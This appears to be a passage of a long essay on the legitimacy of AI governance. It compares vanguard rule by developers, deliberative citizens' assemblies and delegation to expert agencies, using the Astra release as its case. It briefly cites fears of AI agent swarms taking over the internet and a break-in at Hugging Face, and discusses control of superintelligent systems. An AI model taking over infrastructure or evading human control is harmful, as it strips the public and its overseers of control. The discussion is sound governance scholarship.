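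Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave a more careful defence of expert authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), though he was not writing about vanguards. He judges authority by what it does for the people who obey it, and so calls his view the service conception of authority. People already have reasons to act, such as reasons not to poison themselves or crash into each other. Raz holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act on such reasons better by following the first person's orders than by working out what to do himself.

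His model is an arbitrator to whom two people take a dispute they can't settle. She should decide it on the reasons that already apply to them, not on what would suit her. Once she has decided, they should stop weighing those reasons themselves and do as she says, since otherwise there was no point in going to her.

Authority of this kind varies with the person and the subject. A government agency may have authority over most people about which medicines are safe, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than the agency does. Raz also makes an exception for matters in which it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well, such as whom to marry.

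Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that on Raz's account people needn't follow an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to check its track record for themselves. Rost is writing about government by a superintelligent machine, which people might be unable to check at all. A milder version of the problem already exists when a company releases a model with a new and dangerous ability. That ability has no track record, and the best evidence about the safeguards may be in a report that the company keeps private.

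Raz's conception of authority also concerns orders, and OpenAI gave the public none when it released Astra. The conception applies much better to orders given to OpenAI. Suppose an outside inspector tells OpenAI to stop a training run. OpenAI's staff already have excellent reasons not to cause a disaster, but competition and the hope of profit may cloud their judgement, so they may well act on those reasons better by obeying the inspector than by deciding for themselves. If so, Raz's argument more readily supports the authority of independent experts over AI companies than the authority of AI companies over anybody else.

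### Careful people should lead, because others will build it anyway

The version of this view that developers favour starts from competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and that it is a mistake to see AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Because a sizable number of organisations can build AI, he thinks a careful company can lower the risk for everyone, and he founded Anthropic in 2021 on that theory.

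Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He believes customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

A leading company can do more to improve its rivals' practices, but Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic. If its example improves other companies' practices enough to lower the risk to 7%, but the faster race adds two percentage points, the total is 9% and everyone is slightly safer. If the faster race adds five points instead, the total is 12% and everyone is worse off, even though Anthropic's intentions and safety work are the same. Both effects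 are very hard to measure, and the people best placed to estimate them work for Anthropic, so they have a stake in the answer.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever came to believe that nobody could build it safely. That is a serious commitment, but it leaves Anthropic to judge whether AI can be built safely.

Every developer can make the same argument about itself. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, finds it in the speeches of OpenAI's Sam Altman. He calls such people "humanity's reluctant guardians", who warn of a catastrophe and then present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to prevent it. He thinks their real motive is profit, but his evidence doesn't show this, since a person can profit from a belief and still hold it sincerely. Even if every chief executive is sincere, they can't all be more careful than the rest, and the argument gives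 each of them a reason to keep competing.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener man will take it. Many people think George should accept and work slowly. Yet even they wouldn't say the job gives him the right to decide whether his country uses the weapons. If others would do the work anyway, that may excuse someone for taking part in a dangerous project, but it doesn't give him authority over it.

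### Ending the danger and handing on the rest

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives the minority a larger but briefer task. The essay is about "pivotal acts", drastic steps that would stop anyone from destroying the world with AI. Soares says that, ideally, a competent worldwide collaboration would manage the arrival of advanced AI. Since none exists, he argues, the job falls to whoever happens to be closest when the time comes, and he doubts that a committee would do it well.

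Soares agrees with his critics that a small group must not decide how the future goes. He thinks the group that builds the first such AI should use it to end the immediate danger, then pass every larger question to some healthy process that leaves room for people to change their minds. He would let neither the group nor today's majority impose its morals. If the Romans had fixed their moral code for all time, everyone since would have had to live with it, and he sees no reason to think present opinion deserves to be permanent. For that reason he also rejects an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on the whole future. He adds that it shouldn't matter who is in the group if it does the job properly.

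This is a better argument than the usual claim that experts know best, because it limits what the experts may use their power for. The first half of the plan is the difficult part. To stop everyone on Earth from building a dangerous AI, a group would need enormous power over other people, probably for years, and it would also decide when the danger had passed. Lenin, too, expected the coercive state to wither away once it had done its work. Soares does not claim that the minority is likely to succeed, and he thought it far more probable that the developers would fail to control their AI at all. In 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls on governments to agree to a worldwide halt, so he now places his hopes much more in persuading the public and its leaders than in a pivotal act.

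### Experts who want to slow down

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking for a way to slow AI down, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, including company leaders such as Amodei, his Anthropic colleague Jack Clark, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

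The signatories wanted the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi notes that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

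The signatories blamed competition for the lack of a way to slow down, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for this problem in its headline. Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma would both rather go slowly together than race together, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Careful builders conclude from this competition that they must stay in front, while the signatories concluded that somebody needs to bind all the companies at once. This is hardly a vanguard view, since they asked a government to act and claimed no power for themselves.

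In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and speed limits with their governments' help, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

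Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could have learned as little from the models of the time as psychologists could learn about people from bacteria. Now, he says, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right both times, but he was also judging when caution should begin. In 2023 he and his colleagues acted on their judgement, while those who wanted a pause could only publish letters.

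In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries that leaders who slow their own company down may choose a kind of slowness that suits them. He has studied technology executives' manifestos for years and believes Amodei means what he says. But he objects that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, and that all the proposals happen to benefit Anthropic.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the evaluators are more likely to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

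Karpf is unfair to suggest that Amodei relies on self-regulation alone. In June Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, and in September he asked governments to require evaluators at other companies. Karpf's worry about who pays and protects the evaluators is stronger, and will remain so until a law settles the matter.

The companies can't count on politicians to accept the offer. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump said no to the slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. An AI company that slows down against the president's wishes is putting its leaders' judgement above that of an elected official. Few people would call this usurpation, but the same executives, with the same expertise, could just as well release a model the president wanted held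 back.

### What Amodei and Altman say about public control

Hardly anyone in AI accepts the label "vanguard", and the two best-known chief executives reject the idea behind it. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* (November 2025), Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. According to HotNews' *Șeful unei companii de top din Silicon Valley*, a Romanian report on the interview, the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, and Amodei answered that nobody had. In an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

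His plainest statement came in a post on November 25, 2026, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have for millennia promised faster and better decisions than democracy can make. He thinks that even if they were right, nobody should give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He therefore rejects the fourth step of the vanguard argument outright. He was writing against government by AI, but he also recalled his earlier warnings about AI companies seizing power. On narrower questions, such as which tasks to automate, he did not want a single decision-maker and expected society, governments, companies and consumers each to settle some.

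His remarks about timing are harder to fit with this principle. Obsolete quotes a February 2026 podcast interview in which Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to the written principles for Claude. He said he wouldn't do it yet "because the legislative process is so slow", which is an argument from efficiency. In September he told CBS that he could imagine a group of elected governments jointly overseeing the technology, though he wasn't sure about "handing over" his company and thought the arrangement would take years. He could reply that writing principles for a product isn't governing a country. That reply gets weaker as the product gets more powerful, and he expects it to become very powerful soon.

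Altman made a bolder promise ten years earlier. He told Tad Friend, for an October 2016 *New Yorker* profile, that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. The public did not elect any members of the board committee that oversaw the release of Astra.

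In September 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported Altman's warning that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. He also said that companies needn't wait for legislation before giving the public reason to trust them. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported that he told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

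Human control differs from public control, however. If ten executives had complete command of a superintelligent system, humans would control it, but almost nobody would have a say. Altman recognizes this difference when he warns about concentrated power, yet much of what he has proposed so far, such as safety cases before large training runs, concerns how developers control their machines.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds a similar gap in two 2024 essays by Altman and Amodei, arguing that both men disown the authority of a prophet while exercising it. They present powerful AI as the next stage of history and their own companies as central to making it go well. Barkett borrows the term "vanguard vision" from the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner and his colleagues, who use it for a picture of the future put forward by the people closest to a technology. Two essays are a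 small sample, and a close reading can't show that they persuaded readers. But it suggests that someone can sincerely reject rule by experts and still decide which futures everyone else gets to discuss.

### Luxemburg on being judged later

The Polish-German revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg shared Lenin's aims but objected to his methods, first in a 1904 reply to his plans for the party. She pointed out that the Russian movement's best tactics had come from strikes that no committee had planned. She thought that a party that left all judgement to its leaders would stop learning, and that a real movement's mistakes were "infinitely more fruitful than the infallibility of the cleverest Central Committee."

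In 1918, Rosa Luxemburg assessed the Russian Revolution from a German prison. The Bolsheviks had taken power in November 1917, won only about a quarter of the vote in the Constituent Assembly elections that followed, and closed the assembly in January after a single sitting. Lenin and his comrades argued that the candidate lists were out of date and that workers' councils were a higher form of democracy. Luxemburg answered that if the assembly was out of date, they should hold new elections without delay. She predicted that without elections, a free press and open argument, public life would die out and a few dozen leaders would rule. She admired the Bolsheviks for daring to act first, but could not accept that they had removed the means by which anyone could judge them.

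Defenders of the AI vanguard can fairly answer the earlier criticism by pointing out that a movement learns from its mistakes only if it survives them. It can survive a failed strike and learn from it, but it may not survive an engineered plague. The same point applies to the vanguard, because a small group can also make a mistake that no one can recover from, and the public's later judgement would then come too late to help.

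A defender of the vanguard view can answer the criticism of 1918 by promising that the group will take only steps that others can undo and will let outsiders watch. This would be an improvement on Lenin. But a promise from people who hold power is most reliable when someone else can enforce it, and a group subject to such enforcement is no longer acting entirely on its own authority.

### Being right and being in charge

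The American philosopher David Estlund raises an objection that would hold even if the experts never made a mistake. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people know better than others what a society should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and suggests the reply, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know exactly what a stranger should eat but has no authority to decide the stranger's meals.

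The best defence against this objection comes from Estlund's own book. He imagines that after a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an able passenger to help with the injured, and the passenger says he never agreed to take orders from her. Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway, because it would be wrong of him to refuse her. Her authority rests on his having no right to say no, whereas hypothetical consent rests on whether he would have agreed under better conditions. A vanguard could similarly argue that if disaster is close and a few people know how to prevent it, the public would be wrong to withhold its consent.

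Some AI decisions might fit that description, such as switching off a system in the middle of an attack. A release usually doesn't. The passenger can see the injured people and has no serious doubt about what they need, whereas specialists who had studied Astra could disagree about whether releasing it would make anyone safer. Someone who says no to a release in those circumstances isn't obviously doing anything wrong. (Emergency powers raise a further difficulty, since people who hold them are often slow to announce that the emergency has ended.)

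### What a guardian would have to know

Dahl thought the demands on guardians were too high for anyone to meet. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that good guardians would need to know what is good for people, know how to bring it about, and reliably want to do so. Specialists usually have only part of the second kind of knowledge. A physicist can calculate what a warhead will do to a city without any special insight into whether to threaten to use it. Dahl also denied that choosing a guardian is like choosing a doctor, because a patient can refuse the treatment or find another doctor.

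The requirement that the minority be virtuous is awkward for AI companies. Plato tried to ensure his guardians' virtue by forbidding them to own property. Anthropic, by contrast, spent the autumn of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that Amodei is genuinely concerned about AI but notes that he is "not worried enough to delay going public."

Someone could answer Dahl by narrowing the expert's job. An expert who decides only whether a model's safeguards work needs some technical knowledge and ordinary honesty, but not an understanding of the good life. The alternative may be a distracted legislature. Dahl himself complained that decisions about nuclear weapons had already escaped democratic control, so a critic of guardians can't assume that democratic institutions would otherwise make such decisions. Whether experts judge these matters better is an empirical question.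 But this answer supports only a narrow technical role, and the decision to release Astra also required someone to judge whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

Expertise about facts doesn't settle that judgement, a point Cannon takes from the American philosopher John Dewey. On this view, democracy's main business is to form and change people's values and to decide what to do with the facts, so it doesn't compete with experts in finding them. Cannon thinks many rationalists make a subtle mistake. They suppose that people who see the facts most clearly probably have better values too, though they wouldn't claim to deduce ethics from clear thinking.

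In his September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, each year of delay will lead to deaths that could have been prevented, but rushing may add to the risk of a catastrophe. Two people could agree on all the probabilities and still want different speeds, perhaps because one of them is ill. Amodei knows far more than either of them about training a language model, but that knowledge doesn't help him decide between them.

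The vanguard's best reply is that some values hardly need discussion. Almost nobody wants a plague or a permanent tyranny, so a group that acts only to prevent such things isn't choosing values for anyone. Soares limits his minority to roughly that task. The reply justifies the goal, but people who share it can still disagree about how much freedom, wealth or medical progress to give up for a little more safety.

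Altman conceded something like this in a post on November 30, 2026, quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He wrote that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises an essay published the same day, in which OpenAI proposed to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Experts can interpret perplexity better than anyone else, but they can't determine from it how high the limit should be.

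## The deliberative view, that an informed public must weigh the reasons

Suppose OpenAI put its proposed limit on perplexity to a national vote. Many voters would never have heard the word, and a result of 55 to 45 would mostly record their guesses. If OpenAI's researchers set the limit themselves, they would understand the number, but they would also be deciding for everyone else how much danger to accept in return for faster medical progress. Deliberative democrats object to both procedures because neither requires anyone to give the people who will live with the limit a reason they can examine and answer.

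Weinberg (2026) explains in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that, on the deliberative view, collective decisions get their legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind them, not from a sum of preferences. Participants need relevant information and a roughly equal hearing. They should argue about the common good and must be able to trace the outcome back to the discussion.

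A majority vote can fall short of the deliberative standard even if everybody votes. It counts people's current opinions, though many might change their minds after an hour with a hospital's security staff, and the losers learn only that more people disagreed with them. A populist can reply that an equal vote already shows each person respect. Most deliberative theorists accept equal votes, but they think respect also requires an explanation, so they want debate before the vote.

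The deliberative objection to expert rule would apply even if the experts were excellent. With Astra, OpenAI gave outsiders its reasons and its decision on the same day, so anyone who found a flaw in the reasoning that afternoon was too late to affect the release.

### Habermas, Cohen and Rawls

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known test in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). A norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discussion. In such a discussion, anyone with something relevant to contribute may join, everyone has an equal chance to speak, people mean what they say, and nobody threatens or pressures anyone else. Participants therefore yield only to what Habermas calls the unforced force of the better argument.

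For Habermas, a norm's validity comes from surviving an exchange of objections and replies. For example, OpenAI might propose the norm that a developer may give vetted security workers a capability it withholds from everyone else. A Linux maintainer might ask who will pay for all the urgent repairs, and a bank in Brazil might ask whether foreigners are eligible. OpenAI might answer by adding money for the maintainers and an independent body to do the vetting, and the group might then accept a norm that nobody had in mind at the start.

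The word "could" raises the problem of hypothetical consent again, because people who could agree to something may not have done so. Habermas only partly solves this problem. He denies that one person can work through the discussion alone, and he thinks laws are legitimate only if they come from a real, legally organised process of argument. In a working democracy, he expects citizens, newspapers and campaigners to raise problems and parliaments to turn the resulting opinion into law.

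The American philosopher Joshua Cohen described an ideal procedure more exactly in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). It has four conditions:

- *Freedom.* Participants consider themselves bound only by the results of their deliberation and by what makes it possible, and they can act on those results.
- *Reasons.* Anyone who supports or criticises a proposal must say why, and the reasons settle its fate.
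- *Equality.* Everyone may put items on the agenda, propose solutions and vote, and differences in wealth and power don't affect anyone's chance to contribute.
- *Consensus as the aim.* Participants look for reasons that will persuade everybody.

Cohen knew that people might not find arguments that others could accept, in which case they would vote and the majority would decide. He thought this vote would tend to differ from an ordinary one because people would already have spent time looking for such arguments. Real institutions should resemble the deliberative ideal as closely as they can.

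John Rawls, another American philosopher, was more concerned with which reasons people may use. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he argued that citizens and officials owe one another "public reasons" when they settle constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. These are reasons that people of different religions and philosophies can reasonably accept. A claim that a model endangers people's lives is a public reason, but "God forbids thinking machines" and "humanity's destiny is to build its successors" are not.

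Rawls also wanted public argument to rest on common sense and on scientific findings that are not controversial. This is awkward for AI, because forecasts about superintelligence are very controversial. Read strictly, his rule would exclude Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within a year, along with confident denials of it. A Rawlsian could relax the rule to admit disputed forecasts if people argue for them from evidence that anyone can check. (Rawls did not require public reasons for every ordinary law, but a model that might kill thousands of people surely raises a question of basic justice.)

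The three philosophers would therefore judge the Astra release differently. Rawls took the American Supreme Court as a model of public reason, and a single judge can meet his standard for reasons by writing a good opinion alone. He would consider OpenAI's claim that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to be the right sort of reason, but would still ask what constitutional power the company had to decide. Habermas would object that the people affected took no part in testing that claim. The release fails Cohen's conditions in a more specific way, because outsiders could neither put "don't release it" on the agenda nor vote on it.

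### A small group chosen by lot

Billions of people can't all question OpenAI's engineers. Weinberg describes the usual trade-off, in which small groups can discuss a subject in depth but include few people, while referendums and public comment periods reach many people but allow little depth. One answer is a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot to resemble the population, who learn about a subject, discuss it, and make a recommendation or decision. The larger ones are usually called citizens' assemblies. DemNext's *AI Governance* reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 of them by November 2021.

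An assembly of 100 people chosen by lot is as much a minority as a company's leadership, but its members don't claim to know better than anyone else, and a different draw would have been just as good. Everyone in the pool has the same chance of a seat, at least in principle, which preserves some of the equality of an equal vote. Members also have different incentives from company leaders, since they wouldn't lose a bonus by delaying a model. In the Denizen podcast episode *Citizens Assemblies*, Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, points out that members can't stand for re-election and so have no campaign to finance.

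Organisers usually select a panel in two stages. First they post invitations to randomly chosen addresses, and most people don't reply. Suppose 20,000 letters produce 1,000 volunteers, of whom 600 have a university degree, in a country where only 35% of adults do. A simple draw among the volunteers would give a panel of 100 about 60 graduates. So the organisers stratify the draw, selecting separately from each group to match its share of the population. They draw 35 of the 600 graduates and 65 of the 400 others.

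The panel now has the right number of graduates, but each graduate who volunteered had about a one in 17 chance of a seat, compared with about one in six for other volunteers. Adding quotas for age, sex, region and income can make the chances very unequal. Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published an algorithm in *Nature* in 2021 that makes the chances as equal as the quotas allow. But no algorithm can make up for the absence of the 19,000 people who didn't answer, who may differ from the volunteers in ways the quotas don't cover, such as how much they trust technology companies.

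Small groups can also end up with no seats by chance. In a pure lottery for 100 seats, a group making up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of getting none. Linux maintainers are a far smaller group, so an assembly on GPT-6 Cyber would almost certainly have to hear from them as witnesses.

The members then hear evidence over several weekends from specialists, campaigners and people with a direct interest. They question these witnesses and can often ask for others. Between sessions they talk at small tables, where a facilitator stops the most confident speaker from taking over. Ideally, people who arrive with opposite views have to explain them to each other. The members draft recommendations based on their conclusions and vote on them, and approval often requires well over half the votes.

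What happens to an assembly's recommendations depends on the body that commissioned it. Traditionally, officials reply to them months later. Chwalisz describes a different process in Paris in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues. In the 2023–24 cycle of the city's permanent assembly, members met politicians and civil servants three times and turned 43 ideas on homelessness into a bill with 20 measures. The assembly approved the bill, and the elected city council then debated it and passed it into law. Citizens who disliked the bill could therefore still hold their councillors responsible for it.

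### An assembly to pace the frontier

On September 23, 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for slower progress, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of the leading AI companies and national governments (Landemore and Tang, 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*).

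Landemore and Tang reject the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma and compare it instead to a stag hunt, a story game theorists take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and if anyone does, the others get nothing. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare stands for the lead that a company or country can gain by racing on alone.

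Suppose two companies are in a stag hunt where each gets 4 if both slow down, 3 if it races, and 0 if it slows down alone. If *p* is the probability that its rival slows down, a company expects 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is more than three quarters. Two companies that both want to slow down may still race because each is only 60% sure that the other will slow down. Better information about each other's plans could stop them from racing.

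So assurance would do most to bind the developers. Landemore and Tang want verification, so each side can see whether the others are keeping to the pace, and a witness every side believes. They think the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit are a start. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, which will hardly reassure a rival company, let alone the Chinese government. No government would need to hand control of AI to a world authority.

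Assurance alone works only if the race is a stag hunt. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 5 instead, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The race would again be a prisoner's dilemma, and even perfect trust would not end it. Landemore and Tang believe a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government would disagree if it expected the lead to bring lasting military dominance or thought the danger exaggerated, and assurance would then have to come with penalties.

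Membership would cause difficulties too. An assembly of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 17 members from China and 4 from the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The Chinese members would go home to a government that punishes dissent, so they could hardly speak as freely as Habermas and Cohen require. Ordinary members also couldn't inspect a data centre, so they would depend on the evaluators for the facts. They could still decide how much risk is acceptable, and they wouldn't be working for anyone in the race.

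In August, Landemore had set out a slower and broader plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It would produce a global constitution for AI, stating what people want the technology to do and what it must never do. In the first of three tiers, companies would use their chatbots to question hundreds of millions of users, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. In the third, if time allowed, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The idea of a global assembly goes back to Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Organisers have begun building one, though Patel and Wilson (2025),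 in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that it would deal with climate first.

Landemore compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court would enforce it, but governments and campaigners could invoke it, and those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. She admits many countries that signed the declaration violate it daily.

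The chatbot tier would be fast, but it is the least deliberative part of the plan. People would mostly be answering a machine, and companies with a large stake in the result would own the AI that summarised their answers. Weinberg warns that if 200 of 10,000 comments raise a concern about one immigrant neighbourhood, an AI summary may fold them into a vague category or drop them. Landemore recognises the danger and adds that AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. She would have several models debate and record their disagreements, and she relies on the later human tiers to correct the draft. If there were never time for those tiers, the result would be a text that AI companies had largely produced.

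### The People's AI Constitution Council

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has a narrower proposal with a more definite incentive. Developers write "constitutions" that set out the values and rules their models should follow. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) would have a People's AI Constitution Council decide which constitutions are good enough for models that the American government buys.

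A lottery would pick 100 people from across the United States to serve two-year terms. Before starting, they would spend three months studying AI and the latest thinking on model constitutions. Experts in government and industry would compile the course, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would probably help compile and vet it.

The council would then select three constitutions, without drafting any itself. AI companies, universities and nonprofit research groups could submit candidates, and so could members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI would check the submissions for missing parts and undue risks and evaluate how models trained on each one behave, but it would have no vote. The three constitutions would last two years, after which the next council could keep, amend or replace all three. If new capabilities made one inadequate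 before then, CAISI could recall the council and suggest amendments.

No law would make a company adopt any of them, but a company that refused would lose access to the federal contracts that require one, and Frazier expects few to give up that money. He also expects large firms and other buyers to prefer models that meet the same standard. This gives the council more practical power than a list of principles would have, but that power depends on how much the government buys, and a developer with enough private customers could ignore the council.

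Frazier presents the scheme as a sketch and says the details may hide fatal flaws. One difficulty is that a company would need only one of the three constitutions. If two were strict and one lenient, every company could choose the lenient one, so the council would have to treat the most lenient constitution it approved as the real standard.

The council would also have no say over most of the decisions in the Astra case. Its constitutions would govern how a model behaves, not whether a company trains it, releases it or publishes its weights. OpenAI could have trained Astra on an approved constitution and still released it on September 3. And 100 Americans would be choosing values for models that people use all over the world, which is hard to reconcile with Habermas's test.

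### Why should everyone else accept the result?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont shares the deliberative ideal but thinks that giving such panels the power to decide betrays it. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that this would require everyone else to defer blindly to the panel members.

Suppose 60 members of a panel of 100 arrive opposed to releasing a model, much like the country as a whole. After four weekends of evidence, 65 support the release. The panel no longer resembles the public, which is the change the organisers hoped for. A woman who wasn't chosen still opposes the release. She can't know whether the evidence would have changed her mind, because she hasn't heard it and has no particular reason to think that the members who share her age and schooling also share her values.

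Defenders of panels say that people defer to others all the time. Lafont answers that they usually keep some control when they do. A voter, for example, can choose a politician for her programme and remove her later. Panel members have made no promises to voters and will never face them in an election. Chwalisz thinks this protects members from lobbying because they don't need to seek re-election, but Lafont thinks it also deprives the public of a way to hold them to account. If she is right, a panel with the final say lacks this accountability to the public, as OpenAI's leadership does, even though the panel's members are more representative and have no shares to sell.

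An easy reply is to make the panel advisory. Lafont herself thinks such panels can be useful, because they can show the public that its considered opinion differs from current policy, and campaigners can use the result to demand change. The woman in the example would then have arguments to read but no duty to obey. But an advisory panel is easy to ignore, and if a legislature makes the final decision, the decision's legitimacy depends on the legislature too.

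A referendum after the assembly lets everybody vote on the final decision. The woman can read the panel's reasons, decide how far to trust them and vote no. If she follows the panel because she has no time to study Astra, her deference is at least voluntary. But most voters will not have deliberated, so an advertising campaign could undo a month of careful argument. A referendum also gives the populist a majority decision, informed by the assembly. Landemore's preference for adding referendums where possible suggests that the deliberative and populist views can be combined.

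Either reply takes time. A panel that began Frazier's three-month course on August 7, when OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra, would have finished two days after the release of GPT-6 Cyber. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests using slow procedures before and after an emergency instead. One assembly can set the bounds within which officials may act quickly, and a later one can review whether they acted legitimately. The first assembly might set the level of cyber risk above which a company may not make a general release, and the public would have time to contest the rule before anyone applied it.

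*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that research on AI and democracy gives too much attention to temporary panels of this kind. It recommends studying the lasting publics through which people form opinions and act together. Lafont's argument supports this recommendation, since a good panel can't help people who never hear about its reasoning.

### Who writes the question and picks the experts

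A panel can reason well about the wrong question. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of collecting public input on AI. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that the company's call for proposals invited discussion of topics that AI companies find troublesome but left out those central to their profits, such as who decides on the release of new versions. The results would also be non-binding unless OpenAI chose otherwise. An assembly on the tone of a chatbot's answers could meet all of Cohen's conditions except the requirement that members can change the agenda.

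DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports that one speaker questioned whether organisations can ever commission real oversight of themselves or are only seeking legitimacy. She thought such experiments were useful building blocks for something else. A company can learn from a panel it pays for, but if it can also choose the question, select the witnesses and discard the answer, the panel has no more power over a release than a focus group.

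Having a different body set the agenda would help. Since 2019, the German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent council of citizens, chosen by lot, who pick the subjects for later assemblies. A similar council for AI could put the question of whether anyone should train a particular model on the agenda without a developer's permission.

Choosing the experts is harder, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. Frazier would let industry experts help prepare his council's course. They could bias members without lying, for example by spending eleven weeks on how to write a good constitution and one on whether to build the model, which would suggest to members that the second question matters less. Organisers can reduce this bias by having critics and developers agree on the materials, publishing them, and letting members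 call their own witnesses.

Secrecy limits what public deliberation can do. Publishing OpenAI's internal report on Astra's safeguards so that an assembly could read it might increase the danger. A few inspectors with security clearance could read it and tell the members what they think, but the members would have to trust the inspectors' judgement on the most important evidence.

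## The delegation view, that experts may use powers the public has granted

People already trust experts to judge evidence that the public never sees. In the United States, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read the trial results for a new heart drug, including some commercial secrets, and decide without a referendum whether it can go on sale. A committee at the Bank of England also sets interest rates without a referendum, though its decisions change what millions of people pay for their homes. Thatcher (2022), in *Reversing delegation*, notes that elected governments have handed extensive powers to unelected bodies like these since the 1980s.

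Defenders of the delegation view think such decisions are legitimate because elected representatives gave the experts limited power and can take it back. They agree with the vanguard that experts don't need to ask the majority every time. But they would ask who gave OpenAI's experts their power.

### When to lend power, and how

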